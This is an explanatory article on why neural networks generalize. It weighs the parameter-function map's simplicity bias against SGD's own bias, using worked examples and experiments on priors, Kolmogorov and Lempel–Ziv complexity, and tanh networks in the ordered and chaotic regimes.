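# Do neural networks generalize because of their architecture or because of their optimizer? Simplicity bias and the claim that SGD acts as a Bayesian sampler

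## The puzzle and the two candidate explanations

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. It combines an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, with these parameters through layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output, such as the label "cat". The parameters are weights, which set how strongly one unit of the network affects another, and biases, which shift a unit's output up or down. The architecture, which stays fixed, is the number of layers, their width and how the units connect.

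To train a network, an engineer collects examples with known answers (the training set) and gives the parameters random starting values. A procedure called an optimizer then changes the parameters step by step. The standard optimizer is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. At each step, it takes a small random batch of training examples and computes the loss, a smooth measure of how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Adam and several other popular optimizers are variants of SGD.

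Training error is the share of training examples that a network gets wrong, and a fitting network is one with no training error. Test error is the share it gets wrong on examples not used in training. A network generalizes when its test error is low. It overfits when it matches the training set but does poorly on other examples.

### Why capacity cannot be the answer

Classical statistical learning theory ties generalization to capacity, which is roughly the range of labellings that a class of functions can match. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the reasoning for non-specialists. If a class is too poor to match arbitrary labels, then a function from it that does match the training labels has probably found a real pattern, and its test error will be close to its training error, though this guarantee weakens as the class gets richer.

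Large networks are flexible enough to fit random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. An image network with about 1.65 million parameters, trained on these labels, reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing would give with ten classes. Trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set, but scored 85.75% on the test set. Neither run used explicit regularization, which means techniques added to discourage overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights. Adding two such techniques raised the test score on true labels only to 89.05%. On ImageNet, which has well over a million training images in a thousand classes,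 a larger network fitted 95.20% of random labels without having its settings tuned for the task.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a suitable two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can match any labels on n examples with d input numbers each. For CIFAR-10, at the image size they used, this is roughly 102,000 parameters, a small fraction of the number in their network.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random-label runs rule out the idea that "effective" capacity is low because SGD reaches only a small, well-behaved part of what the architecture can express. The optimizer and its settings were the same for real and random labels, so SGD can reach functions that fit pure noise. If the effective class were small, training error on the random labels should have been high, but it was not.

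With a class of functions this rich, the training set doesn't determine what the network outputs on other inputs. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that take seven bits as input and return one bit, so there are 128 possible inputs. If a network is trained on 64 of them, 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) fit the training set perfectly but differ on the other 64. A learner that chose among these functions with equal probability would do no better than chance on the unseen inputs, because for every function that gets a given unseen input right, another gets it wrong and agrees everywhere else. Networks do much better than chance when the rule behind the data is simple, so something must favour some of the fitting functions over others.

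Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disputes that this is mysterious and reproduces the random-label behaviour with a very high-order polynomial and a penalty that grows with the order of each term. This polynomial can fit noise, but it fits a straight line when the data lie on one. Wilson adds that long-standing theorems bound a function's test error in terms of the probability assigned to it before seeing the data, however large the class of functions. But these theorems hold for any such assignment of probabilities, and they give tighter bounds for functions with higher probability, whether or not those functions are simple. A preference for simple functions helps only when the true rule is also simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly object that the classical guarantees concern the simplicity of whole classes of functions, and say they know of no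 theorem that connects an individual function's simplicity to generalization.

### Architecture or optimizer

One candidate explanation for this preference is architectural bias. Many different parameter settings compute the same function, and some functions may have vastly more settings than others. If most of the settings that fit the training data compute functions that generalize well, almost any method of finding a fit will tend to find one of those functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued for this view in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They pointed out that networks still generalize under quite different optimizers, and that plain gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step and so lacks SGD's randomness, performs within a few percentage points of SGD. They allowed that SGD may help,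 but argued that it does not appear to be the fundamental source of generalization.

The other candidate is optimizer bias, a preference that the training procedure itself adds. The cleanest illustration, which Zhang and colleagues worked through, is a linear model with more parameters than training examples, so that infinitely many settings fit exactly. Each SGD step adds some multiple of a training input to the vector of parameters. A vector that starts at zero therefore always remains a weighted sum of training inputs, and only one exact solution has that form: the one with the smallest norm, or length. Nothing in the data singles it out. The update rule and the starting point do. (A small norm is not a reliable sign of good generalization even here. On handwritten digits, a preprocessing step halved the test error of the minimum-norm solution while its norm rose from about 220 to about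 390.)

The optimizer explanation has been the conventional one, but the evidence remains mixed. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) found that in small networks, the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows.

### Three probabilities

Comparing the two explanations requires a way to measure how likely a function is with and without an optimizer. The starting point is the parameter-function map, which sends each parameter setting θ to the function f_θ that the network computes. An optimizer changes the parameters, but generalization depends only on the resulting function. Experimenters usually treat two networks as computing the same function if they give the same labels on a fixed training set and test set.

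Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, define three probabilities on this basis. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network computes f when its parameters come at random from a stated distribution P_par:

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] P_par(θ) dθ

The term 1[f_θ = f] equals 1 for settings that compute f and 0 otherwise, so the integral gives the total probability of the settings that compute f. This total is the volume of f.

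The Bayesian posterior, P_B(f|S), keeps only the functions that fit the training set S and rescales them to sum to one:

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

Here P(S) is the total prior probability of all fitting functions. The rescaling leaves the ratio between any two fitting functions unchanged, so the posterior keeps whatever bias the prior has among them. Drawing parameters at random until they fit the training set, a procedure known as guess and check, yields one sample from P_B(f|S).

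The optimizer distribution, P_OPT(f|S), is the probability that training from a random start ends at f. It is usually written P_SGD(f|S) when the optimizer is SGD. To estimate it, Mingard and colleagues trained the same architecture from many thousands of random starts and counted how often each function appeared. They stopped most runs after the first epoch that ended with zero training error, and discarded runs that never reached zero.

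Suppose a tiny network takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and outputs 0 or 1. The correct outputs alternate: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Inputs 1 to 4 form the training set, and inputs 5 and 6 form the test set. There are 64 possible functions, four of which fit the training set. Suppose those four have a combined prior probability of 0.10. Two optimizers, X and Y, each train the network from many random starts.

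| Answers on inputs 1–6 | Test errors | Prior | Bayesian posterior | Optimizer X | Optimizer Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0101 01 | 0 of 2 | 0.060 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 0101 00 | 1 of 2 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0101 11 | 1 of 2 | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 0101 10 | 2 of 2 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Dividing each prior by 0.10 gives the posterior. Choosing evenly among the four functions would give an average test error of 50%. Guess and check does much better, at 22.5%, and since it involves no optimizer, the whole improvement comes from architectural bias. Optimizer X, at 21.5%, ends at the four functions in nearly the same proportions as guess and check. Optimizer Y reaches 3% with the same architecture and prior, so the difference comes from optimizer bias.

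### What "architecture alone" includes

The prior column requires a distribution over parameters, because an architecture alone determines which functions are possible but not how probable they are. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) therefore states every claim about volume relative to a particular distribution, for example a bell curve of a given width for each weight. "Architectural bias" is shorthand for the bias of an architecture together with a distribution.

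How much the distribution of random weights matters depends on the network. Mingard and colleagues report that in networks of tanh units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, a wider spread of weights weakens the bias towards simple functions. In networks of ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, the spread barely changes the prior.

Gradient training also needs a distribution, from which it draws its starting weights, and this role is easy to confuse with the distribution's role in guess and check. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, studied ReLU classifiers in which multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive constant changes the size of the outputs but never the chosen label. Rescaling the random weights of such a network therefore leaves P_B(f|S) unchanged, but it strongly affects where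 SGD ends up, and so changes P_SGD(f|S). The effect can be large in bigger networks as well. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with SGD at a low learning rate and varied only the scale of the starting weights. Training accuracy stayed above 99.5%, while test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%. With Adam instead of SGD, test accuracy varied by 4.3 points.

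### Three claims of rising strength

The debate mixes three claims that need separate evidence.

The weakest claim, simplicity bias, concerns only untrained networks. It says that randomly drawn parameters tend to give functions with short descriptions. The formal measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes f. Nobody can compute K(f) in general, so experiments use stand-ins such as the compressed size of the function's list of outputs. Several experiments support simplicity bias, but it does not guarantee generalization, since a bias towards simple functions doesn't help when the true rule is complicated.

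The volume hypothesis goes further, holding that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up most of the volume. A random network that fits the data will therefore usually do well on new examples. Unlike simplicity bias, this hypothesis depends on the data. Pakman and colleagues stress that whether a function generalizes depends on the right answers for inputs outside the training set, as well as on the network and the training set.

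The strongest claim is that SGD acts as a Bayesian sampler, meaning that P_SGD(f|S) is close to P_B(f|S) for each function f. Mingard and colleagues defend this claim as a good first approximation and conclude that the primary explanation of generalization is the bias of the parameter-function map rather than a special property of SGD. The claim does not follow from simplicity bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues had already argued for simplicity bias, but to apply their error bounds to trained networks, they needed a separate, informal assumption that SGD samples close to uniformly from the parameters that fit the training data.

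The sampler claim does not follow from the volume hypothesis either. Madhow and Wang (2026) proved in *Deep lifts* that parameters drawn uniformly from those that fit the data generalize, provided a sufficiently small network can explain the same data and there are enough examples. Their proof does not establish which of these parameters SGD finds. Optimizer Y in the table is a case where the volume hypothesis holds and the sampler claim fails, and real networks can behave in the same way. When Peleg and Hein trained small networks to tell handwritten 0s from 7s using 16 images, random networks that fit the images averaged 82.8% on the test set, while properly initialized networks trained with SGD averaged 96.3%. These figures can be read as supporting either explanation, since architecture accounts for most of the improvement over chance, but SGD removed almost four-fifths of the remaining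 errors.

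## Untrained networks: why random parameters give simple functions

In a network with a single unit, we can work out by hand how random parameters favour some functions over others. Suppose the unit has two inputs, u and v, each 0 or 1. It computes w₁u + w₂v + c, with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias c, and outputs 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 16 ways to assign outputs to the four possible inputs, each defining a different function, so a procedure that chose uniformly among these functions would produce each one with probability 1/16, or 3/48.

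Now suppose each of the three parameters takes a random value between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely. The unit always outputs 1 if four sums are positive: c, c + w₁, c + w₂ and c + w₁ + w₂. If c = 0.5, each weight and the total of the two must be above −0.5, which is true of 53% of all pairs of weights. The function AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, requires a negative c. If c = −0.5, each weight must be below 0.5 while their total is above 0.5, which is true of only 3% of pairs. A constant output is easy to get because c appears in all four sums and shifts them in the same direction. AND is harder to get because the first three sums must be negative and the fourth positive, even though all four are built from the same three numbers.

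Averaging over every value of c gives these shares:

| Outputs on 00, 01, 10, 11 | Function | Share of parameter settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | always 1 | 13/48 |
| 0000 | always 0 | 13/48 |
| 0011 | copy the first input | 2/48 |
| 0101 | copy the second input | 2/48 |
| 0111 | OR | 2/48 |
| 0001 | AND | 1/48 |
| 0110 | XOR | 0 |

Eight other functions divide the remaining 15/48, and none has more than 2/48. drocta, a commenter on the blog post *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, calculated the shares for always 1, OR and AND, and the same method gives the rest. XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, never occurs. It would need c + w₁ and c + w₂ to be positive, but c and c + w₁ + w₂ not to be. This is impossible because both pairs have the same sum, 2c + w₁ + w₂. A hidden layer (a layer of units between the inputs and the output) makes XOR possible. For example, one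 hidden unit can be active only on the input 10 and another only on 01, and the output unit adds the two.

The example shows that volumes can be very uneven, but it is too small to show a general preference for short descriptions. Copying an input is one of the simplest functions, yet its share is below the even share of 3/48. The case for a general preference rests on a theorem about random computer programs and on experiments with larger networks.

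### From random programs to random parameters

Kolmogorov complexity applies to any string x, not only to functions. K(x) is small for a million zeros and about a million bits for most strings of a million coin flips. Switching programming languages changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for long strings but can exceed the complexity of short ones. K(x) is uncomputable because no general method can determine which candidate programs will finish running.

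Now feed random bits to a universal computer, one that can run any program. If no valid program is the beginning of another, a particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l). The shortest program for x has K(x) bits, so x appears with probability at least 2^(−K(x)). In 1974 Leonid Levin proved the harder half of what is now the coding theorem, that all the longer programs for x together add no more than a constant factor:

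2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + O(1))

The O(1) term does not depend on x. If we ignore it, an output is about a thousand times as likely as one whose shortest description is ten bits longer.

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result for any map that a computer can evaluate on all its inputs. The weaker result is needed because a neural network is not a universal computer and its parameters are not programs. In the parameter-function map, an input is one setting of all the parameters, and an output is the function the network computes with that setting. Rounding the parameters to finite precision makes the number of settings finite.

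The derivation uses a function's probability to describe the function. A program tabulates how often each function f occurs across all parameter settings. It then gives common functions short codewords, as Morse code does for common letters. A standard coding scheme gives f a codeword of about 1 − log₂ P(f) bits, so a function that occurs once in a thousand draws gets about 11 bits. The program and the codeword together specify f, so K(f) cannot be much larger than their combined length. If the program is short, rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + O(1)).

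To make this usable, Dingle and colleagues replaced K(f) with a computable stand-in, K̃(f), and absorbed the unknown constants into two numbers:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) − b)

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on the function. The constant a sets how fast the upper bound on probability falls as complexity rises. When a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the bound. A rough estimate of a is log₂ N divided by the largest value of K̃, where N is the number of functions the map can produce, and this usually gives a value between 0.1 and 10. The constant b moves the whole bound up or down, and its default value is 0. The derivation covers true Kolmogorov complexity when K(f) is large. Replacing K with K̃ is an assumption, which its proposers tested on maps such as RNA folding and a model of financial trading.

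The map must meet five conditions. It must be simple, meaning that it takes far fewer bits to describe than a typical output does. It must have many more inputs than outputs, so that outputs can differ in probability. It must also have many outputs and be nonlinear. Finally, it must not produce many pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π, which have short programs but look complex by any practical measure of complexity.

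Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that neural networks meet all five conditions. To compute the parameter-function map, one reads the parameters, puts them into the architecture and evaluates the network on every input. For n input bits, the length of this procedure's description grows only with the logarithm of n, while a typical function takes 2^n bits to write down. They considered the last condition the least understood, and their main evidence for it was that no function in their samples had both high probability and high measured complexity.

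### What the bound leaves open

The bound does not prove that a map is biased, because a map that gave all N functions the same probability, 1/N, would also satisfy it. The bound is about 1/N for the most complex functions and higher for all the others. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the bound gives the direction of the bias if a map is biased, but that separate evidence is needed to show that the bias exists.

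A complicated map can be strongly biased without favouring simple outputs. Dingle and colleagues multiplied strings of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 grid of random entries, each −1 or 1, then replaced negative results with 0 and the rest with 1. Over half the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the output strings, but a string's probability was unrelated to its complexity. The pattern in the output came mostly from the grid, which takes 1,024 bits to specify. When they built the grid from a single simple row, shifted by one place each time, simplicity bias appeared. The grid in these experiments resembles a network layer with fixed weights. In the parameter-function map, the weights are the random input rather than part of the map, so the map stays simple however irregular the weights are.

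Even if each simple function is far more probable than each complex one, a random draw could still usually be complex, because there are far more complex functions. A commentary from the University of Oxford explains that the same is true among functions that fit a training set, so a network needs a strong bias toward simple functions to outweigh the greater number of complex ones. The bound does not guarantee a bias that strong.

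Researchers have since reported simplicity bias in many other systems, including protein shapes and models built from differential equations. But *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) says that the theory of which maps show this bias is incomplete. Researchers therefore have to use experiments and proofs about particular architectures to establish whether neural networks have the bias and how strong it is.

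### Counting the functions of a small network

In the main experiment, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. A list of the outputs on all 128 possible inputs describes the network's function completely. There are 2^128 such lists, about 3.4 × 10^38, and the researchers checked that the network can express almost all of them. They drew parameters from normal and uniform distributions of several widths, computed the 128 outputs for each draw, and counted how often each list appeared. Most of the samples had 10 million draws, and the largest had 10 billion.

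If every function were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one function twice in 10 billion draws would be less than one in 10^18. But some functions appeared many times, which shows that the draws were biased toward them. The estimated probabilities spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample size could resolve. The choice of parameter distribution made very little difference to the overall curve.

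To estimate the full range of probabilities, the researchers ranked the functions by frequency. The function at rank r had a probability close to 1/(r ln N), where N is 2^128. This formula, a version of Zipf's law, has no adjustable parameters. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%, and if it holds for every rank, the most probable function is about 10^39 times as likely as the least probable. Ten billion samples cannot measure probabilities below about 10^(−10), so they cover only about the top eight orders of magnitude of this range, and the other thirty or so are extrapolation.

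For complexity they used a measure based on the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm. The algorithm reads a string from left to right and cuts it into "words", each of them a stretch that has not occurred before. A repetitive string needs few words and an irregular one needs many. For a string of n bits, the measure is

K_LZ = log₂(n) × (words reading forwards + words reading backwards) / 2

except that a constant string gets just log₂(n). With 128 bits, log₂(n) is 7. A constant function therefore scores 7, and the alternating string 0101…, which breaks into three words, scores 21.

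In a sample of 100 million draws, every high-probability function had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, and probabilities stayed below an upper bound of the predicted form, which falls as complexity rises. The analysis excluded functions that occurred only once, because their true probabilities may be far below one in 100 million. Many of the functions that appeared were simple but rare, which the bound permits.

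They also varied the number of layers. Going from a single unit to two hidden layers added more complex functions, most likely because the larger network can express more of them. Beyond two hidden layers, the set of possible functions hardly grew, and probability shifted towards simpler functions. They expected extra parameters to make little difference once a network can express every function, since the bound depends on the network only through a and b.

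Counting how often each function appears is impractical for realistic networks. For a four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, the researchers restricted the input to 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and drew 250 random parameter settings. They then estimated the probability of each resulting set of labels with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that very wide random networks approximate. More probable labellings had a lower critical sample ratio, which is the share of images that have a differently labelled input close by. This is much weaker evidence than the small network provides, because it covers only 250 labellings, estimates their probabilities instead of counting occurrences, and measures sensitivity to small changes rather than description length.

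### Proofs that the bias exists

In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved that the bias exists in one simple case, the perceptron (the one-unit network from the start of this section) with n binary inputs and no bias term c. Let t be the number of the 2^n possible input vectors for which it outputs 1. If the distribution of the weights is unchanged when any weight changes sign, then every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^(−n).

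The proof draws the weights in two stages, first their sizes and then their signs. Take two inputs, with weights of size 1 and 2. The input 00 always gives a sum of zero, and therefore an output of 0. The sums for inputs 10, 01 and 11 depend on the signs:

| Signs of the weights | Sums for 10, 01, 11 | t |
|---|---|---|
| +, + | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| −, + | −1, 2, 1 | 2 |
| +, − | 1, −2, −1 | 1 |
| −, − | −1, −2, −3 | 0 |

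The four sign patterns are equally likely, and each gives a different t. Mingard and colleagues showed that this one-to-one match holds for any number of inputs and for all sizes except a set of probability zero.

With seven binary inputs, each value of t has probability 1/128. Only the constant function has t = 0, so its probability is 1/128. If every possible function were equally likely, it would be 1/2^128. Seven perceptron functions have t = 1, and their average probability is 1/896. Around t = 64, the 1/128 is divided among a great many functions. Functions that give the same answer for nearly all input combinations are therefore much more probable on average than balanced ones.

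Lopsidedness, which the paper measures by the entropy of the share of 1s, is a crude form of simplicity. A lopsided function has a short description, since one can specify it by listing its exceptions. The paper shows that a logical formula for the function needs fewer than 2n × min(t, 2^n − t) connectives (operations such as AND and OR). But the alternating string 0101… has the same entropy as a balanced string with no pattern. In samples, the seven most probable functions with t = 64 each copy one of the inputs, which suggests that the perceptron is also biased toward simplicity among functions with the same t. This further bias is unproven, and it was weaker when the weights came from a uniform distribution than when they came from a bell curve.

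For deeper networks, Mingard and colleagues proved that adding a ReLU layer never raises the average entropy, provided the layers are infinitely wide and the bias terms are either absent or sufficiently spread out. With enough layers, the effect becomes too strong to be useful. The two constant functions take up almost all the probability, because the outputs for different inputs become more and more correlated. They also found one exception to the bias toward low entropy. If inputs are coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, a perceptron without a bias term gives opposite answers to opposite inputs, so its outputs always split evenly. Adding layers quickly restores the usual pattern.

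*Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) studies a different property, the number of input bits that must be flipped to change the output. Its results hold for very wide ReLU networks with random weights and long inputs of n bits. From any given input, the nearest input with a different label is on average at least √(n / (2π ln n)) flips away. If bits are flipped at random, the average number of flips needed to change the label grows in proportion to n. The theorem does not give the constant of proportionality, but a rough argument gives at least n/4 flips, and simulations gave about n/3. If every function were equally likely, the nearest input with a different label would be one flip away on average, and changing the label by random flips would take two on average.

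For a black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels, n is 784. The formula gives about 4.3 well-chosen flips, and the simulations imply about 260 random ones.

The rough argument shows where the difference comes from. Flipping one bit out of n changes the output by about 2/√n of its typical size. Random changes partly cancel, so h flips move the output by about 2√(h/n) of that size, which becomes enough to reverse its sign when h is near n/4. Someone who picks the most damaging bit each time avoids the cancellation and needs far fewer. The argument depends on the strong correlation between the outputs for similar inputs, the same property that made constant functions common in the one-unit example. (With tanh units the growth with n is the same, but the distances can be much shorter in deep networks.)

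In experiments on networks with two hidden layers, the formula for the distance to the nearest input with a different label was accurate to within 1.5% for inputs of about 100 bits or more. De Palma and colleagues also trained 400 networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. After training, this distance stayed close to the untrained value of 4.3 for random bit strings and was considerably larger for real digit images. The property thus survived training on this task, although a network trained on a task where the label depends on a single bit would have to lose it.

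### Simple in what sense?

The title of De Palma and colleagues' paper mentions simple functions, but the theorems establish insensitivity to changes in the input. Insensitive functions always have fairly short descriptions, but some functions with short descriptions are extremely sensitive. The standard example is parity, which outputs 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd. Parity can be programmed in one line, and even its table of outputs, 0110100110010110…, follows a simple rule of repeatedly appending a copy of everything so far with the 0s and 1s swapped. But flipping any single input bit changes the output, and De Palma and colleagues conclude that the probability of a random network computing parity shrinks exponentially as n grows.

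This supports the complaint that the experiments measure something other than Kolmogorov complexity. In the comments on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, one commenter called it extremely misleading to say that functions of low Kolmogorov complexity have large volumes, because the measures used detect only some of the ways to compress a function. Chris Mingard, the first author of the perceptron paper, agreed that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure here. He had mentioned it because of the coding-theorem argument, whose bound seems to describe the relation between probability and complexity well for several different measures.

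Lempel–Ziv complexity has its own faults. It depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, even though that order isn't part of the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider this effect negligible for simple orderings such as counting upwards. The measure also does not capture some regularities that networks can use. The same researchers found that trained networks did better than chance on some functions with the highest possible Lempel–Ziv score, and suggested that the networks' bias reflects a stronger notion of complexity than Lempel–Ziv.

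Their main defence is that the result does not depend on the measure of complexity. In the seven-input network, a function's probability also fell as its complexity rose on three other measures: the length of the shortest logical expression the researchers could find for it, and two measures of how often its output changes when the input changes slightly. To test whether entropy alone could explain the link between complexity and generalization, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units on functions that output 0 and 1 equally often, which all have the same entropy. Test error still rose with Lempel–Ziv complexity. This rules out the most trivial explanation, that the bias is only a preference for giving most inputs the same answer.

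This evidence does not settle whether random networks favor functions with short descriptions or functions that are insensitive to changes in their input. The complexity measures agree on most functions, partly because a function whose output seldom changes scores low on all of them. Parity separates the two properties, because it has a short description but its output changes whenever any input bit flips. Random networks seldom produce parity, so in this case the bias follows insensitivity. A preference for insensitive functions is narrower than a general preference for short programs, but it may be the useful one for photographs, where a small change to the pixels seldom changes the right label.

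A related objection is that a finite table, which lists output bits in a fixed order, keeps little information about which inputs are close together and which are far apart. Two functions on photographs could have equally compressible tables and yet differ greatly in how smoothly they vary across the space of images. Experimenters use finite tables because they can only estimate probabilities by counting if the same function can come up twice. The CIFAR-10 test partly answers the objection, because the critical sample ratio depends on distances between images, but it was also the least direct of the tests.

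The other main objection is that a function can have a short description without having a large volume, even though a large volume implies a short description. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) gives an example from a seven-input perceptron. One function outputs 1 only on the inputs 1000000 and 0100000, and another only on 1000000 and 0111111. The two have similar complexity, but the second is much less probable. The input 0111111 shares 1s with many other inputs, so its weighted sum tends to rise and fall with theirs, which makes it hard to give it a different output from nearly all of them. The difference in probability comes from how a perceptron adds up its inputs, which no measure of the output table's description length would reveal.

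Dingle and colleagues (2019) reply that functions far below the ceiling have little combined probability. Such a function can come only from unusually regular parameter settings, which are rare. All the functions at least Δ bits below the ceiling therefore have a combined probability of at most about 2^(−Δ+1), up to the usual unknown constant. For Δ = 10 that is roughly 0.2%. So most random draws produce a function near the ceiling, even if most functions lie far below it. Data from a two-layer neural network and several other maps roughly followed this bound.

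The reply works for the typical random network, but generalization depends on the true rule behind the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect networks to do well on real problems because real problems have structure and therefore short descriptions. But a short description does not guarantee a large volume, so the true rule, or something close to it, must also be among the simple functions to which the architecture gives a large volume. If the rule resembles parity, its short description gives no reason to expect that a random network that fits the training set will get new examples right.

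## Experiments that weaken or redirect the bias towards simplicity

Random networks tend to compute simple functions, but this may not be why trained networks tend to generalize, because networks share many other properties that could be responsible. Researchers can test the link by changing the bias towards simplicity and measuring whether test error changes with it. In their 2025 study, Mingard and colleagues called the lack of such a test the weakness of earlier work, including their own. Most networks don't let researchers change the bias by much, so they used tanh networks, whose bias depends on the spread of their random weights.

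### Ordered and chaotic networks

A tanh unit passes on a small signal almost unchanged but flattens a large one to nearly −1 or 1. In a deep stack of such units, the spread of the weights, σ_w, determines how differences between inputs change from layer to layer. In the ordered regime, where σ_w is small, the differences shrink until the network gives almost the same output for every input. In the chaotic regime, where σ_w is large, most units sit near −1 or 1. A slight difference between two inputs flips a few units from one extreme to the other in one layer and more in the next, and after enough layers the two outputs bear little relation to each other. ReLU units have no upper limit, so ReLU networks do not become chaotic in the same way.

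*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, showed that the bias disappears at the chaotic extreme, in infinitely wide and deep tanh networks as σ_w grows without limit. The outputs for different inputs become independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every labelling of m inputs has probability 2^(−m). How quickly the bias fades as σ_w grows remains an open question.

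The main experiment used networks with seven input bits and ten layers of 40 tanh units. Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million sets of parameters at each of several values of σ_w from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1, in the ordered regime, the prior over functions was almost the same as for ReLU networks and followed the same Zipf curve. At σ_w = 8, far into the chaotic regime, no function appeared more than once, but they estimated by extrapolation that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. At σ_w = 1, Zipf's formula puts the most common function at about 4 × 10^36 times the average.

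### Why a strong bias can still be too weak

A factor of 10^25 sounds ample, but the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Suppose that the probability of a single function falls as 2^(−αK), which treats the simplicity-bias bound as an equality. The probability of drawing any function of complexity K is then

P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

If α = 1, the two factors cancel, and a random network is equally likely to have any complexity. If α = 0.9, a function that is 100 bits more complex is 2^90 times less probable, but there are 2^100 times as many functions that complex, so as a group they are about a thousand times as likely to occur. Mingard and colleagues found that P(K) was nearly flat at σ_w = 1 and rose steeply with complexity at σ_w = 8.

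### What happened to test error

They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, using a variant of SGD, and tested them on the other 64. They did this from 1,000 random starts for each target function, which is the rule the network has to learn. When the target was simple, the σ_w = 8 networks made many more test errors than the σ_w = 1 networks. The gap narrowed as the target became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets.

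As the priors would suggest, the functions found by training from σ_w = 1 were typically simpler than the target, and those from σ_w = 8 were typically more complex. For one target, with 100 training inputs, no σ_w = 8 solution among 10,000 samples had a Lempel–Ziv complexity below about 70, and no σ_w = 1 solution had one above about 70. For comparison, the highest complexity among 100 million random strings was 179.

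An experiment without a neural network also supports the idea that complexity itself matters. The researchers used a learner that chose with equal probability among the functions that fit the training set, and excluded functions above a complexity limit. Its test error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and rose linearly as they raised the limit. When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learner usually could not fit the training set. Limits above the target's complexity made little difference to the σ_w = 1 networks, because these networks seldom produced the excluded functions anyway.

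The pattern also appeared in image classification. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, on 1,000 images from MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits) and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. Test error rose with σ_w and with depth, both of which push a network further into chaos. Corrupting 25% or 50% of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of a small σ_w. There are too many functions here to repeat the full analysis, so the image results are weaker evidence for the cause of the trend.

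These experiments order targets by description length, but a short description does not ensure a large volume, as with parity in the previous section. Mingard and colleagues tested parity and another such target in their preprint, using five input bits and 16 training inputs. The other target was the output string 1001 repeated eight times, which is as regular as 0011 repeated eight times. The σ_w = 1 network learned the 0011 string, which copies one input bit. The 1001 string requires the network to check whether two bits are equal. It never appeared in 100 million random draws, and the trained network generalized less well on it. The network did worse than guessing on parity. With seven input bits and 100 of the 128 inputs for training, the same architecture generalized well on both parity and the equality rule, perhaps because the training set already contained so much of the table.

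### Architectures with other characteristic complexities

The tanh experiments change one setting of one architecture, whereas *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys many architectures and settings. Its basic networks take two numbers as input and return one. Evaluating a network with random weights on a 64 × 64 grid of inputs produces a greyscale picture of its function, which may be a smooth gradient, a few soft blobs or something close to random noise.

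They measured the complexity of these pictures in three ways. The first splits a picture into waves of different frequencies and takes the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave:

C(f) = Σ |f̃(k)| · ‖k‖ / Σ |f̃(k)|

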